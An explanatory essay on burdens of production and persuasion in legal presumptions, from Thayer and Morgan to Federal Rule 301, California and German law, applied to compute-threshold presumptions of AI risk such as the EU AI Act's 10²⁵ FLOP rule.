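# Burden of production versus burden of persuasion in presumptions of AI risk

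## What a presumption does, and the two burdens of proof

A presumption is a legal rule that requires a decision-maker to treat one fact as true once someone has shown another, unless the other side rebuts it. Courts have long used presumptions for questions that are hard to prove directly, such as whether a letter arrived. Legislators have begun to use them for artificial intelligence. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). These are the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure training compute, the total computation used to train a model.

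A developer can try to rebut such a presumption. If minimal contrary evidence is enough, the rule does little more than make developers file paperwork, but if they must persuade a sceptical regulator, the presumption may stand for nearly every model it covers.

A presumption is a rule about what to conclude when evidence is missing. The California Evidence Code (2009) defines it as an assumption of fact "that the law requires to be made" from other established facts, and states that it is not itself evidence. Lawyers call the fact that triggers a presumption the basic fact and the fact that follows the presumed fact. In the AI Act's rule, the basic fact is the amount of compute, and the presumed fact is that the model has high-impact capabilities.

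### The posted letter

In the textbook example, someone proves that they addressed a letter correctly, stamped it and posted it (the basic facts), and the law presumes that it arrived (the presumed fact). The official commentary to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (2014) gives two reasons for this presumption: posted letters probably arrive, and a sender has great difficulty proving receipt any other way. Other presumptions rest on social policy or on the convenience of running a trial.

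In 2020, the Vermont Department of Taxes mailed Jason Okie an assessment. Once a taxpayer receives such a notice, they have a limited time to contest the bill. The department proved that it had sent the notice first-class to the address on file and that the notice had not come back as undeliverable. Under a Vermont statute, mailing is presumptive evidence of receipt. Okie said, without swearing an affidavit, that the notice never came, and the department objected that a mere denial should not be enough. In *State of Vermont Department of Taxes v. Jason Okie* (2024), the Vermont Superior Court held that the denial was enough to make the presumption disappear, so the department had to prove receipt at a hearing without it.

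Okie's denial did not have to convince anyone, because the presumption had shifted only the burden of production, one of two duties that the phrase "burden of proof" covers. Benson (2008), in *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume*, credits the Harvard law professor James Bradley Thayer with distinguishing the two in 1898. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for the decision-maker to consider it. A party who fails to meet it loses the point at once; in a jury trial, the judge directs a verdict on it without the jury deliberating. This burden can pass back and forth between the parties as the evidence comes in. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the decision-maker is still unconvinced after weighing all the evidence. It matters only at the end, and it generally stays with the party who had it at the start.

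In North Dakota, a presumption shifts the burden of persuasion too, so Okie would have had to show that the letter more likely went astray than arrived. If the hearing left the judge exactly undecided, Okie would lose in North Dakota, but the department would lose in Vermont because it still had to prove receipt. Legal systems have never agreed on which effect a presumption should have, and American states are still divided between Thayer's view and that of his critics.

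A third term, the standard of proof, describes how convinced the decision-maker must be. The usual civil standard is "more likely than not", which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard, and the criminal standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt", is higher still. A legislature can set the standard separately from the burden. Under the California Evidence Code, the holder of legal title to a property is presumed to be its full beneficial owner, and only clear and convincing proof rebuts that presumption. Under the same code, if a presumption would establish an element of a crime, the defendant can rebut it by raising a reasonable doubt.

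The standard for meeting the burden of production is lower and less settled than the standard for the burden of persuasion. Vermont requires "some evidence" that the letter did not arrive. Michigan's courts require "substantial" evidence, which Benson describes as more than a scintilla but possibly less than a preponderance.

### Inferences and conclusive presumptions

Two other devices look like presumptions. One is the inference, a conclusion that the decision-maker may, but need not, draw from the evidence. Courts have sometimes held that proof of posting a letter supports only an inference that it arrived. The 1870 case *Huntley v. Whittier* called this a "mere inference of fact", which the jury was to weigh against evidence that the letter never came, and the burden of proof stayed on the sender throughout. The California Evidence Code's *§ 641* (1965) instead makes the letter's arrival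 a true presumption, though one that shifts only the burden of production. If the recipient brings no evidence, a California jury that accepts that the letter was posted must find that it arrived, whereas the jury in *Huntley* was free to decide either way.

The other device is the conclusive presumption, which allows no rebuttal. For example, a statute might treat a tax notice as received on the day of posting, whatever happened to it afterwards. Receipt then no longer matters legally, and the deadline really runs from posting. For this reason North Dakota Courts call conclusive presumptions "not presumptions at all" but statements of substantive law. Lawyers also use "presumed" more loosely in everyday speech. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* points out that the maxim that everyone is presumed to know the law just means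 that ignorance is no defence.

An AI rule can work as a conclusive presumption without being called one. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This duty depended on compute alone, so a company could not avoid it by showing that its model was harmless.

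### A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has dangerous capabilities, and a developer has trained one with 2 × 10²⁵. That is about the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, judging by a comparison in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The developer believes its model is harmless and submits its low scores on a few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The regulator suspects that the model could do better. This suspicion is reasonable because the same article reports that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would.

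Whether the rule applies to the model depends on which burden the presumption has shifted, the standard of proof, and who decides. The table holds the decider constant and varies the other two. It assumes the scores are good enough to meet a burden of production, and it sets "clear and convincing" at 75% certainty only for the arithmetic, since the rules give no figure.

| What the developer must do | Developer submits nothing | Evidence leaves the decision-maker at 50–50 | Decision-maker thinks it 70% likely that the model lacks the capabilities |
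|---|---|---|---|
| Produce some evidence; the regulator must then prove the capabilities more likely than not | Presumption stands | Model escapes | Model escapes |
| Persuade, on a "more likely than not" standard | Presumption stands | Presumption stands | Model escapes |
| Persuade, on a "clear and convincing" standard | Presumption stands | Presumption stands | Presumption stands |

The same weak scores can remove the presumption of risk under one rule and have no effect under another. The middle column probably matters most in practice, because a few benchmark results will often leave an honest reader unsure.

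The presumption in the first row is slightly stronger than it looks. When a presumption disappears, the basic fact remains in evidence with whatever weight it deserves, as the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes notes in its commentary. The regulator can still argue that models trained with this much compute usually have the capabilities in question, and if that argument and its own tests leave the decision-maker 60% sure of danger, the regulator wins. But it can no longer rely on the presumption, so it has to gather evidence to prove its case.

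Courtroom burdens presuppose two opponents and a neutral judge, but AI rules often assign these roles differently. A regulator may be both the developer's opponent and the first judge of its evidence, with a court reviewing the decision later, if at all. Or the rule may let the developer decide for itself that the presumption does not apply, which is known as self-certification. A developer that interprets its own scores generously can then meet a "clear and convincing" standard as easily as a lower one, at least until somebody checks. Checking requires staff, and the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 when the EU was about to gain the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

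### Why AI rules use presumptions

To regulate models with dangerous capabilities directly, someone must first find out which models have them, and compute is much easier to establish. The EU AI Act's *Recital 112* notes that training takes a great deal of planning, including the allocation of compute in advance, so a developer can know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for training in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy some 10,500 chips for ten weeks, which a developer would have to arrange deliberately. An early trigger also lets duties such as protecting the model from theft begin during training.

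Capabilities, on the other hand, can be reliably identified only after the developer has built the model, and measuring them is slow and expensive. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes competing benchmarks with no agreed standard, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) whose results depend on who does it and how. It adds that tests can reveal that a capability exists, but proving that a model lacks one is far harder. This matters for rebuttal because it makes the burden of persuasion heavy for whoever carries it. The law firm Cravath (2026) argues that a test made up of several qualitative factors would leave companies too unsure of their position and would discourage innovation, although the firm doubts whether FLOP is the right thing to count.

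Another reason for a presumption is that the developer holds the evidence, including the model, the training records and the unpublished test results. Outsiders need deep access to run serious tests, and developers have been reluctant to give it. The number of models makes this harder for a regulator. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and a small office cannot build a case from scratch against each of them. A presumption lets the office start from a model's training compute and leaves the developer to come forward with other evidence. The presumption that a mailed letter arrived helps the sender for much the same reason, since the recipient is better placed to know what arrived.

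The analogy is limited because a correctly posted letter nearly always arrives, whereas compute is "only a crude proxy for model capabilities", as Heim and Koessler write, and a cruder one for risk. They recommend it as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and they want companies to be able to drop precautions that later prove unnecessary. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a stronger objection, that the relation between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, because much depends on how people use a model after training. If that is right, a presumption based on compute will catch some harmless models, and fairness requires a real chance to rebut it.

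The basic fact is also harder to check than it sounds. Cloud companies that rent out the chips could in principle confirm how much compute a developer used, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU and the US have both relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. A developer that reports its own figures supplies both the fact that triggers the presumption and the evidence against it.

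### "Prove your model is safe"

Campaigners and researchers often say, more simply, that AI companies should have to prove that their models are safe. Contributors to online forums on AI safety debated this demand in 2023, and much of their disagreement came from different assumptions about what it leaves unspecified.

One exchange began with a post that objected to testers' habit of treating a model as safe whenever they found nothing wrong. The post argued that developers should carry the burden of proof instead, because the possible harms were extreme, some dangerous properties might go undetected, and companies had far more money and expertise than outside auditors. Under this proposal, a government or government-approved body would review what the companies submitted.

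One reader agreed but suggested calling it a "burden of evidence". This reader expected that, in practice, a company would report that it had put some effort into red-teaming and had found no problems. That is a burden of production, and the developer with the weak benchmark scores could probably meet it within a week. Another reader took the word "prove" literally, especially since the author had spoken of safety beyond a reasonable doubt. This reader objected that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so the proposal amounted to a ban on AI development. The objection assumes a burden of persuasion at the highest legal standard. The author replied that regulating development in this way was quite different from banning it, and hoped that regulators would be flexible about the kinds of evidence they accepted, such as arguments from how a company had trained its model.

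Readers also disagreed about the choice of decision-maker. The original post cited the US Food and Drug Administration as a model because it makes drug companies demonstrate safety before they sell. Some readers thought that agency was too cautious and preferred aviation regulators. The reader who feared a ban also said that if officials applied the rule less literally, a company might satisfy a regulator with a six-thousand-page filing, or by proving a narrow point that had little to do with the dangers under debate, such as that its model never produces a racial slur.

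## Thayer, Morgan and the rules that followed them

For most of the twentieth century, American evidence scholars argued about how much a party must do to rebut a presumption. The two main answers are named after Harvard law professors James Bradley Thayer and Edmund Morgan. Thayer held that the opponent only has to produce some evidence, while Morgan held that the opponent should have to persuade the factfinder. Courts and legislatures have since adopted both views, along with several compromises. If a legislature writes only that a large model is "presumed" dangerous, a judge has to choose among them.

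### Thayer's bursting bubble

Thayer set out his theory in *A Preliminary Treatise on Evidence at the Common Law* (1898). In his account, the burden of persuasion never moves during a trial, because the rules of pleading, or some other rule of practice, have already fixed what each side must establish. On this view, a presumption cannot shift that burden and can only make the other side produce evidence, which Thayer called its "characteristic and essential work" (quoted in Broadfoot, *Presumptions Under Arizona Law*, 1993).

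Under Thayer's theory, a presumption decides a point only when there is no evidence against it. A court presumes that a posted letter arrived, but once the recipient testifies that it never came, the presumption drops out and the court weighs the evidence in the ordinary way. Later lawyers compared the presumption to a bubble that bursts, and one likened presumptions to bats, "flitting in the twilight but disappearing in the sunshine of actual facts".

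Thayer's followers made his theory stricter. In their version, any evidence that could support a finding for the opponent ends the presumption, even if nobody believes it. Thayer wrote that the amount needed "is determined by no fixed rule". He thought it might be just enough to call for an answer, or enough to exclude all doubt. *Presumptions* (Helman, 1944), a review of the debate for Canadian lawyers, points out how little of this flexibility survived.

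### Morgan's reply

Bohlen (1920) made the first serious challenge to Thayer's school in *The Effect of Rebuttable Presumptions of Law upon the Burden of Proof*, noting that it had cited no authority for treating the burden of persuasion as a matter of pleading. He argued that courts create each presumption to meet some need, so its force should depend on that need. Some presumptions could reasonably disappear once believable contrary evidence came in, while others should require the opponent to persuade the court.

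Morgan developed this idea in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1931 by sorting presumptions according to the reasons behind them. Some exist only because a court needs an answer. When two people die in the same accident, for example, a rule about who died first settles a point that nobody can prove. Morgan accepted that these presumptions could shift only the burden of production. Other presumptions exist because the party they work against has better access to the evidence. If goods pass through several carriers and arrive damaged, courts presume that the last carrier did the damage, since the owner could not watch the journey. Morgan saw little objection to making that carrier persuade the court that it did not.

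He wanted to go further where a presumption serves a social policy, or where the opponent relies on something unusual. He thought an insurer that refuses to pay for a violent death because it claims the death was suicide should have to prove that claim, since most violent deaths are not suicides.

Morgan's main complaint was that, under the strict version of Thayer's rule, evidence that nobody believes can destroy a presumption. In *McIver v. Schwartz*, a Rhode Island case that Broadfoot recounts, an employee driving his employer's car damaged the plaintiff's property. The law presumed that the employee had permission and was on the employer's business. Only the employer, who was the defendant, testified otherwise, and neither the judge nor the jury believed the testimony. Under the strict rule, the testimony still destroyed the presumption, and the plaintiff, who had no other evidence on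 the point, had to lose.

John Henry Wigmore, the leading American writer on evidence and a follower of Thayer, compared a presumption to a fair pitch in baseball, which counts as a strike unless the batter hits it. Helman replied that disbelieved evidence is a swing and a miss, but under the strict rule it has the same effect as if there had been no pitch.

Morgan came to accept that sorting presumptions by purpose had a practical defect, since a judge would have to work out each one's purpose in the middle of a trial. In 1933 he proposed that most presumptions should either shift the burden of persuasion or at least survive until the jury thought the presumed fact as likely to be false as true. By 1937 he preferred a single rule, already in use in Pennsylvania, under which every presumption shifts the burden of persuasion.

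Morgan had criticised Thayer for giving the same effect to presumptions that existed for different reasons. He recognised that he was now doing the same, which weakened his case somewhat. He replied that the burden of persuasion decides a case only when the decision-maker finds the evidence evenly balanced, and he thought that any presumption worth creating deserved at least that much weight.

### The vote of 1941

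Morgan had a chance to turn his view into law when the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts model laws, made him the reporter for its model code of evidence. The draft that reached the members in 1941 was a compromise. It shifted the burden of persuasion only where the basic fact was some evidence of the presumed fact, because a 1929 Supreme Court decision seemed to forbid shifting it otherwise.

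The law teachers on the committee generally supported Morgan, and the judges opposed him. Judge Augustus Hand said the subject had left him "converted, reconverted, unconverted, deceived, disillusioned", and he doubted that trial judges could reliably tell one kind of presumption from the other. Judge Lummus of Massachusetts thought Morgan exaggerated the harm done by Thayer's rule. Under that rule, a jury that hears a recipient deny getting a letter can still infer that it arrived because it was mailed, so the two rules differ mainly in which side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Judge Learned Hand also opposed the draft and warned the members that he would not work on it if they sent it back. The members voted 59 to 42 for Thayer's rule.

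Thayer has had academic defenders too. *In Support of the Thayer Theory of Presumptions*, a law review article, argued that courts mostly reached acceptable results but that their reasoning was confused. It proposed a narrower definition of "presumption" as part of the solution.

### Cleary and Allen

Edward Cleary's *Presuming and Pleading* (1959) gave Morgan's side a broader argument. In every lawsuit, lawmakers have divided the disputed facts between those the claimant must prove and the defences the defendant must prove. They make this division on grounds of fairness, policy and probability, and they create presumptions on the same grounds. If those grounds justify making a defendant prove a defence, Cleary saw no reason to give a presumption a weaker effect. The argument undermines Thayer's premise that the burden of persuasion belongs to a separate body of law that presumptions cannot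 affect.

Ronald Allen took this idea further in *Presumptions in Civil Actions Reconsidered* (1981). He argued that "presumption" is a label for several separate decisions, about who must bring evidence, who must persuade and what a jury should hear, and that courts could make each directly. Allen's *How Presumptions Should Be Allocated* (1994) shows that courts have used presumptions to get information out of the party that holds it, to favour some claims over others, and to nudge juries that might misjudge a kind of evidence.

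Courts have also used presumptions to change the law slowly. When local officials first put up signs advising drivers to slow down for a bend, courts began to presume negligence if a driver ignored one, and the driver could rebut this with some evidence of careful driving. Later the driver had to persuade the jury. Eventually exceeding the posted speed was negligence, whatever evidence the driver offered. A presumption of risk based on a compute threshold could become impossible to rebut in the same way. But the courts made the signs binding because long experience had shown them to be sensible, and compute thresholds have no such record yet.

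Allen also thinks that people overrate the burden of persuasion. It matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced, whereas the burden of production decides every case in which neither side has good evidence. On this view, Thayer's presumption already achieves much of what Morgan wanted. That may be true in cases about posted letters and damaged goods, but an AI developer will nearly always have some benchmark scores to submit, so it will rarely lose for failing to produce evidence.

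### What bursts the bubble, and what is left

Most courts ask whether a reasonable jury could find from the opponent's evidence that the presumed fact is untrue. The evidence textbook that vLex hosts reports general agreement on this test but much less on how to describe it. Some courts have accepted a "scintilla" of evidence, some have required "substantial evidence", and others have required enough to make the presumed fact no more likely to be true than false. The last version comes close to Morgan's rule, since the opponent has to show that the presumed fact is at least as likely to be false as true, though not that it is more likely to be false.

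Many decisions in Washington State instead required the contrary evidence to come from one or more disinterested witnesses. An AI developer's own benchmark results would fail this test, but an outside laboratory's report might pass, depending on who paid for it and what access the laboratory had.

After the bubble bursts, the basic fact is still in evidence. In 1922 Zechariah Chafee, another Harvard professor, wrote that some presumptions have a "logical core", an inference that would be reasonable even without a legal rule. In *Presumptions and Burden of Proof*, Méndez (2003) gives the example of a company that must show that its letter accepting a contract arrived. A secretary testifies to copying the address, putting on the right postage and dropping the letter in the mailbox. If the other side denies receiving it, a California judge doesn't mention the presumption to the jurors, who weigh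 the secretary's account against the denial. The company's case still goes to the jury because a reasonable person can infer from the mailing that the letter arrived.

The plaintiff in *McIver* lost because the basic fact was too weak to support a finding by itself. Under Thayer's rule, a party in that position loses as soon as the presumption bursts, without reaching the jury. Morgan made this point to the Institute, and said that the presumption was not much needed where the basic fact would have taken the case to the jury anyway. He objected to Thayer's rule chiefly because it removed presumptions in the cases where they made a difference. The choice between the two theories therefore matters most when the basic fact is weak evidence of the presumed fact.

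Training compute is a rather weak proxy, and how weak depends on what the law presumes from it. The EU's presumption is about how a model compares with the most advanced ones. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, more than a hundred models will be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. They cannot all be among the most advanced, so crossing the threshold would by then be poor evidence that a model was at the frontier. A presumption that a model has some fixed level of ability should hold up better over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute.

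### Federal Rule of Evidence 301

The drafters of the Federal Rules of Evidence sided with Morgan. Their version of Rule 301, which the Supreme Court submitted to Congress, required the opponent of a presumption to prove that the presumed fact was more likely false than true. The drafters followed Cleary's argument in their notes, which appear in Justia's *Title 28, Appendix—Rules of Evidence*. They rejected the bursting bubble theory because it gave presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect, a phrase they took from Morgan and a co-author.

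The House Judiciary Committee agreed that Thayer's rule was too weak, but it thought Morgan's was too strong and observed that only a few courts followed it. The committee proposed a compromise in which a presumption would count as evidence of the presumed fact, and the jury would weigh it with all the other evidence. The presumption would not vanish, nor would it shift the burden of persuasion.

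The Senate Judiciary Committee called the compromise, which treated presumptions as evidence, ill-advised. Jurors can weigh a secretary's testimony against a recipient's, but it is hard to see how they could weigh a rule of law in the same way. Two committees of judges and lawyers had already said that "presumptions are not evidence, but ways of dealing with evidence". The senators also pointed to California, which had repealed a similar rule in 1965 after what they called "93 troublesome years". They deleted the compromise and left a rule close to Thayer's, which Congress enacted in January 1975.

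Under the rule's current wording, the party facing a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it originally. The rule applies in civil cases "unless a federal statute or these rules provide otherwise". Congress can therefore give a particular presumption Morgan's effect, and the Supreme Court has read federal employment discrimination law as creating one such presumption. If Congress passed an AI statute that presumed danger above a compute threshold but didn't address rebuttal, a federal court would by default apply the weaker version, which shifts only the burden of production.

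Congress did leave the inference in place. According to the conference report, once the jury has heard contrary evidence, the judge cannot mention a presumption but may tell jurors that they can infer the presumed fact from the basic fact. This gives the party relying on the presumption slightly more help than it would get in California, where the judge says nothing about the presumption. If no contrary evidence comes in, California gives that party more help, because its judges tell jurors that they must find the presumed fact, while federal judges tell them that they "may presume" it. Méndez thinks the federal wording could mislead people into treating a true presumption as an optional inference.

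### California's two classes

California replaced its old rule in 1965 but kept both theories, dividing the presumptions between them. Section 601 of the California Evidence Code puts every rebuttable presumption into one of two classes. Under sections 603 and 604, a presumption that serves no public policy except to help decide the case at hand shifts only the burden of production. Under sections 605 and 606, a presumption that serves some further public policy shifts the burden of persuasion. The code's examples include the validity of marriage and the stability of titles to property. Section 605 was unchanged in July 2026, according to Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 605*.

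California's scheme is a simplified form of the one Morgan proposed in 1931 and later gave up as impractical. California made it workable partly by listing common presumptions of each kind, so that judges need to classify only the others. The listed presumptions that affect the burden of production include those that a mailed letter arrived and that a document is correctly dated. The ones that affect the burden of persuasion include those that a ceremonial marriage is valid and that a person not heard from in five years is dead. Méndez found no cause for undue concern in the cases on unlisted presumptions.

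The California Law Revision Commission, which drafted the code, explained how to tell the classes apart. Many production-class presumptions cover facts that are probably true and seldom disputed. Others exist because the opponent has much readier access to the evidence. A persuasion-class presumption may also rest on probability, but it need not. The commission treated the lack of a logical link between the proved fact and the presumed fact as a strong sign that a presumption belongs in the persuasion class, because only a policy could justify presuming something that experience does not suggest. For example, a person missing for five years is presumed dead so that the family can settle the estate, even though the person may well be alive.

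People can disagree about a presumption's purpose, however. Morgan thought the presumption about when a missing person died existed purely for procedural convenience, while California treats the presumption of death as a matter of policy.

### Where a presumption of dangerous capability belongs

A presumption of dangerous capabilities based on a model's training compute has features of both classes. The developer has the model and the test records, and the commission treats easier access to evidence as one sign of a production-class presumption. A developer's lawyer could add that the public policy lies in the duties the law imposes on developers of dangerous models, and that the presumption is just a convenient way to identify those models.

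The persuasion class is nonetheless the better fit. Section 603 covers only presumptions that serve no policy beyond helping to decide a particular action. An AI rule of this kind would mostly affect developers who never go to court, and it would aim to protect people who are not parties to any dispute. A legislature that presumes danger, when it could have left the regulator to prove it for each model, has probably decided that missing a dangerous model is worse than burdening a harmless one. Under the commission's test, the weakness of compute as a proxy also supports the persuasion class, so developers who stressed that weakness to argue that the presumption was unfair would strengthen the case for placing the burden of persuasion on them.

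The closest listed example is section 669. If someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury that the law was meant to prevent, California presumes that they failed to take due care. This presumption shifts the burden of persuasion, so a driver who injures someone while speeding must convince the jury that speeding was reasonable in the circumstances. Under *res ipsa loquitur*, courts presume negligence when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it, but this presumption shifts only the burden of production. Once the defendant has produced evidence against it, the jury may find negligence only if it thinks negligence more probable than not, as Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010) sets out.

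Both presumptions help injured people, so a general concern for safety does not explain the difference. Section 669 reinforces a safety standard that lawmakers had already set, whereas *res ipsa loquitur* rests on an inference from the circumstances of an accident. An AI presumption written into a safety statute looks more like Section 669, though the match is imperfect because training a large model, unlike speeding, is legal. A court could reasonably disagree, which is a good reason for the statute to specify which burden the presumption shifts.

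Section 669 is also a useful model because it specifies what a person must prove to rebut the presumption: that they did what someone of ordinary prudence who wanted to comply would have done. An AI statute could likewise specify what would count as proof that a capability is absent.

The rules above concern civil cases. If an AI law made dangerous capability an element of a crime, an American prosecutor could not rely on Morgan's rule, because the Supreme Court has held that a presumption may not require the accused to disprove an element of the offence.

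### The German distinction

German civil procedure also has a strong device and a weak one, but they differ in where they come from. The strong one is the statutory presumption, which legislators create. Under section 292 of the code of civil procedure, the opponent can rebut it by proving the contrary, unless the statute says otherwise. This requires full proof, which under section 286 means that the judge must be convinced. The courts describe conviction as a degree of certainty that silences doubt without excluding it completely, so showing only that the presumed fact is more likely false than true is not enough. A statutory presumption is therefore harder to rebut in Germany than under Morgan's rule.

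The same presumption can differ greatly in strength between German and Californian law. Both presume that a person who possesses a movable thing owns it. In California this presumption shifts only the burden of production, so a rival claimant can end it with some evidence. In Germany the rival must convince the judge that the possessor is not the owner.

Judges developed the weaker device, prima facie proof (*Anscheinsbeweis*), for events that typically have the same cause. If one car runs into the back of another, a German court will normally conclude that the rear driver was following too closely or not paying attention. The rear driver can defeat this conclusion without proving the contrary, by establishing facts that make another explanation a serious possibility, such as that the car in front had just cut in from another lane. The other side must then prove fault in full.

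This looks like Thayer's bubble, except that the rear driver must prove that the other car cut in if the other side disputes it. A story that the judge disbelieves does not shake the prima facie proof. Prima facie proof thus avoids the result in *McIver* without shifting the burden of persuasion on the main question.

A compute threshold in a German statute would fall under section 292 unless the statute set another rule. Without a statute, a judge could treat high compute as prima facie proof of danger only if high-compute models were typically dangerous, and compute alone probably does not show that.

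### The rules applied to weak benchmark scores

The developer from the earlier example has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and submits low scores on a few benchmarks. Suppose its dispute with the regulator reaches a court, and the presumption covers dangerous capabilities in general. The scores may be accurate but still be weak evidence, because a developer can get low scores by making little effort to draw out what its model can do. The table shows what happens if the court gives the scores no credit, if it considers the model equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and if it thinks the model is probably harmless. It assumes a reasonable person could have accepted the scores as evidence of harmlessness.

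| Rule | Court gives the scores no credit | Court is evenly divided | Court thinks the model probably harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thayer's rule, Federal Rule 301 and California's production class | Presumption gone; regulator needs the inference from compute or its own evidence | Developer wins | Developer wins |
| Morgan's 1933 minimum (presumption lasts until a tie) | Regulator wins | Developer wins | Developer wins |
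| Morgan's later rule and California's persuasion class | Regulator wins | Regulator wins | Developer wins |
| German statutory presumption | Regulator wins | Regulator wins | Regulator wins |
| German prima facie proof, if a court allowed it at all | Regulator wins | Developer wins if it has proved facts that raise a serious possibility of harmlessness | Developer wins on the same condition |

The assumption about a reasonable person matters a good deal in the first row. A demanding judge could hold that low scores on a few benchmarks, with no evidence of how hard the developer had tried, could not lead a reasonable person to conclude that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. The presumption would then survive even under Thayer's rule. A judge who accepted any "scintilla" of evidence would find the scores sufficient, and the presumption would disappear.

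If the developer produces enough evidence to rebut the presumption, the regulator has to offer other evidence about the model. It may have run its own tests. If it has not, its case is that the model took about as much compute to train as GPT-4, which OpenAI was selling to the public in 2023. A court would probably want more evidence than that before calling the model dangerous.

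## What probability and cost models say about shifting the burden

Let p be the probability the court assigns, on all the evidence, to the model having the presumed capability. Once the developer has produced enough evidence to end the presumption under Thayer's rule, the regulator wins under that rule if p is above 0.5, and under Morgan's rule if p is 0.5 or more. If the court decides on p alone, the two rules therefore differ only when p is exactly 0.5.

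### Ties and ranges

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, compares an exact tie to glancing at a watch at noon, to the billionth of a second. If the strength of evidence varies continuously, the chance of it landing on any single point, including a tie, is zero. The US Supreme Court has also remarked that ties are rare.

In *A Theory of Presumptions*, Yablon (2003) asks why lawyers nonetheless fight so hard over rules that shift the burden of persuasion, and suggests the reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever starting point a question supplies. A court that starts from "this model is dangerous unless shown otherwise" may assign a higher probability to danger than one that starts with no presumption, even on the same evidence.

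Another explanation is that people's beliefs are too imprecise to distinguish 0.5 from nearby probabilities. Kaplow thinks factfinders may experience a range of close cases as ties, so that "more likely than not" works like a requirement of 55%. If the same is true when the developer has the burden, the developer needs p to be below 45%, and the outcome depends on who has the burden whenever p is between 45% and 55%.

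The band can be much wider when the evidence is poor. Suppose the evidence supports only a range for p, from 0.3 to 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes such a belief as a committee whose members each hold a different probability. If the party with the burden must persuade every member, that party loses whether it is the regulator or the developer, because some members are at 0.3 and others are at 0.7. The same happens whenever the range includes 0.5, which is likely when tests are new and nobody knows how much they miss.

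This result depends on requiring unanimity, which the phrase "more likely than not" does not state. Clermont (2015), in *Trial by Traditional Probability, Relative Plausibility, or Belief Function?*, proposes that the court compare its belief in a fact with its belief in the contrary, and set aside any belief the evidence leaves uncommitted. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 then means 0.3 for the capability, 0.3 against it and 0.4 uncommitted, which is a tie. With a range of 0.35 to 0.7, the regulator would win by 0.35 to 0.3 even with the burden on it. On Clermont's approach, the burden of persuasion again matters only in a tie, though poor evidence may make ties more common.

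Raising the standard of proof has a large effect even if p is a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* puts "clear and convincing" evidence at a probability of 0.75 to 0.8, and Kaplow says some people loosely associate it with 75%. If a developer must show to 0.75 that its model lacks the capability, a Morgan presumption holds whenever p is above 0.25. Under Thayer's rule and the ordinary standard, the regulator needs p to be above 0.5. A model with p between 0.25 and 0.5 is therefore covered under Morgan's rule with the higher standard, but not under Thayer's with the ordinary one.

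### What each mistake costs

Decision theory offers a way to choose the threshold. Let F be the cost of wrongly classifying a harmless model as dangerous, and M the cost of wrongly letting a dangerous one out. Classifying a model is a mistake only if it lacks the capability, so the expected cost of classifying it is (1 − p)F. The expected cost of letting it out is pM. Classification is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

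p > F/(F + M).

John Kaplan proposed the original version of this rule for criminal trials in 1968 (Koppl 2018). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If M is nine times F, the threshold is 0.1, so the regulator should classify even some models that are probably harmless. In a criminal trial, the ratio is reversed. If convicting an innocent person is nine times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

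The formula also gives the ratio of M to F at which a legal rule makes sense. Morgan's rule makes sense with the ordinary standard if M equals F, and with a clear and convincing standard of 0.75 if M is three times F. A legislature that considers missing a dangerous model nine times worse than burdening a harmless one would have to make developers prove harmlessness to a probability of 90%, well above what lawyers usually mean by clear and convincing.

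Kaplow's analysis of licensing helps estimate F and M. When an official decides whether to permit a future activity, a mistaken ban loses the benefit the activity would have brought, B. A correct ban prevents the harm, H, but also loses the benefit. If harmful and harmless activities bring the same benefit, F is B and M is H − B, so the threshold is B/H. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the threshold is 0.1. Kaplow's example is a driving test, where the examiner should be much surer of someone who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary motorist.

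Classifying an AI model usually adds duties rather than banning the model. In that case, B is the cost of complying with the duties, and H is only the harm they would prevent. Suppose compliance costs 1 unit and a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm. The threshold would be 0.01 if the duties prevented all of that harm, 0.1 if they prevented a tenth of it, and 0.5 if they prevented only 2 units. Duties that prevent little harm therefore cannot justify a strong presumption, however dangerous the models are.

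Many people will find a threshold below one half hard to accept. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, considers such a threshold a serious problem for cost-based accounts of criminal trials, because it would let a judge convict someone who was probably innocent. Günther rules this out by considering only retributive justice and undeserved punishment when assigning costs. A false conviction then always has a higher cost than a false acquittal, because only the conviction punishes someone who did not deserve it.

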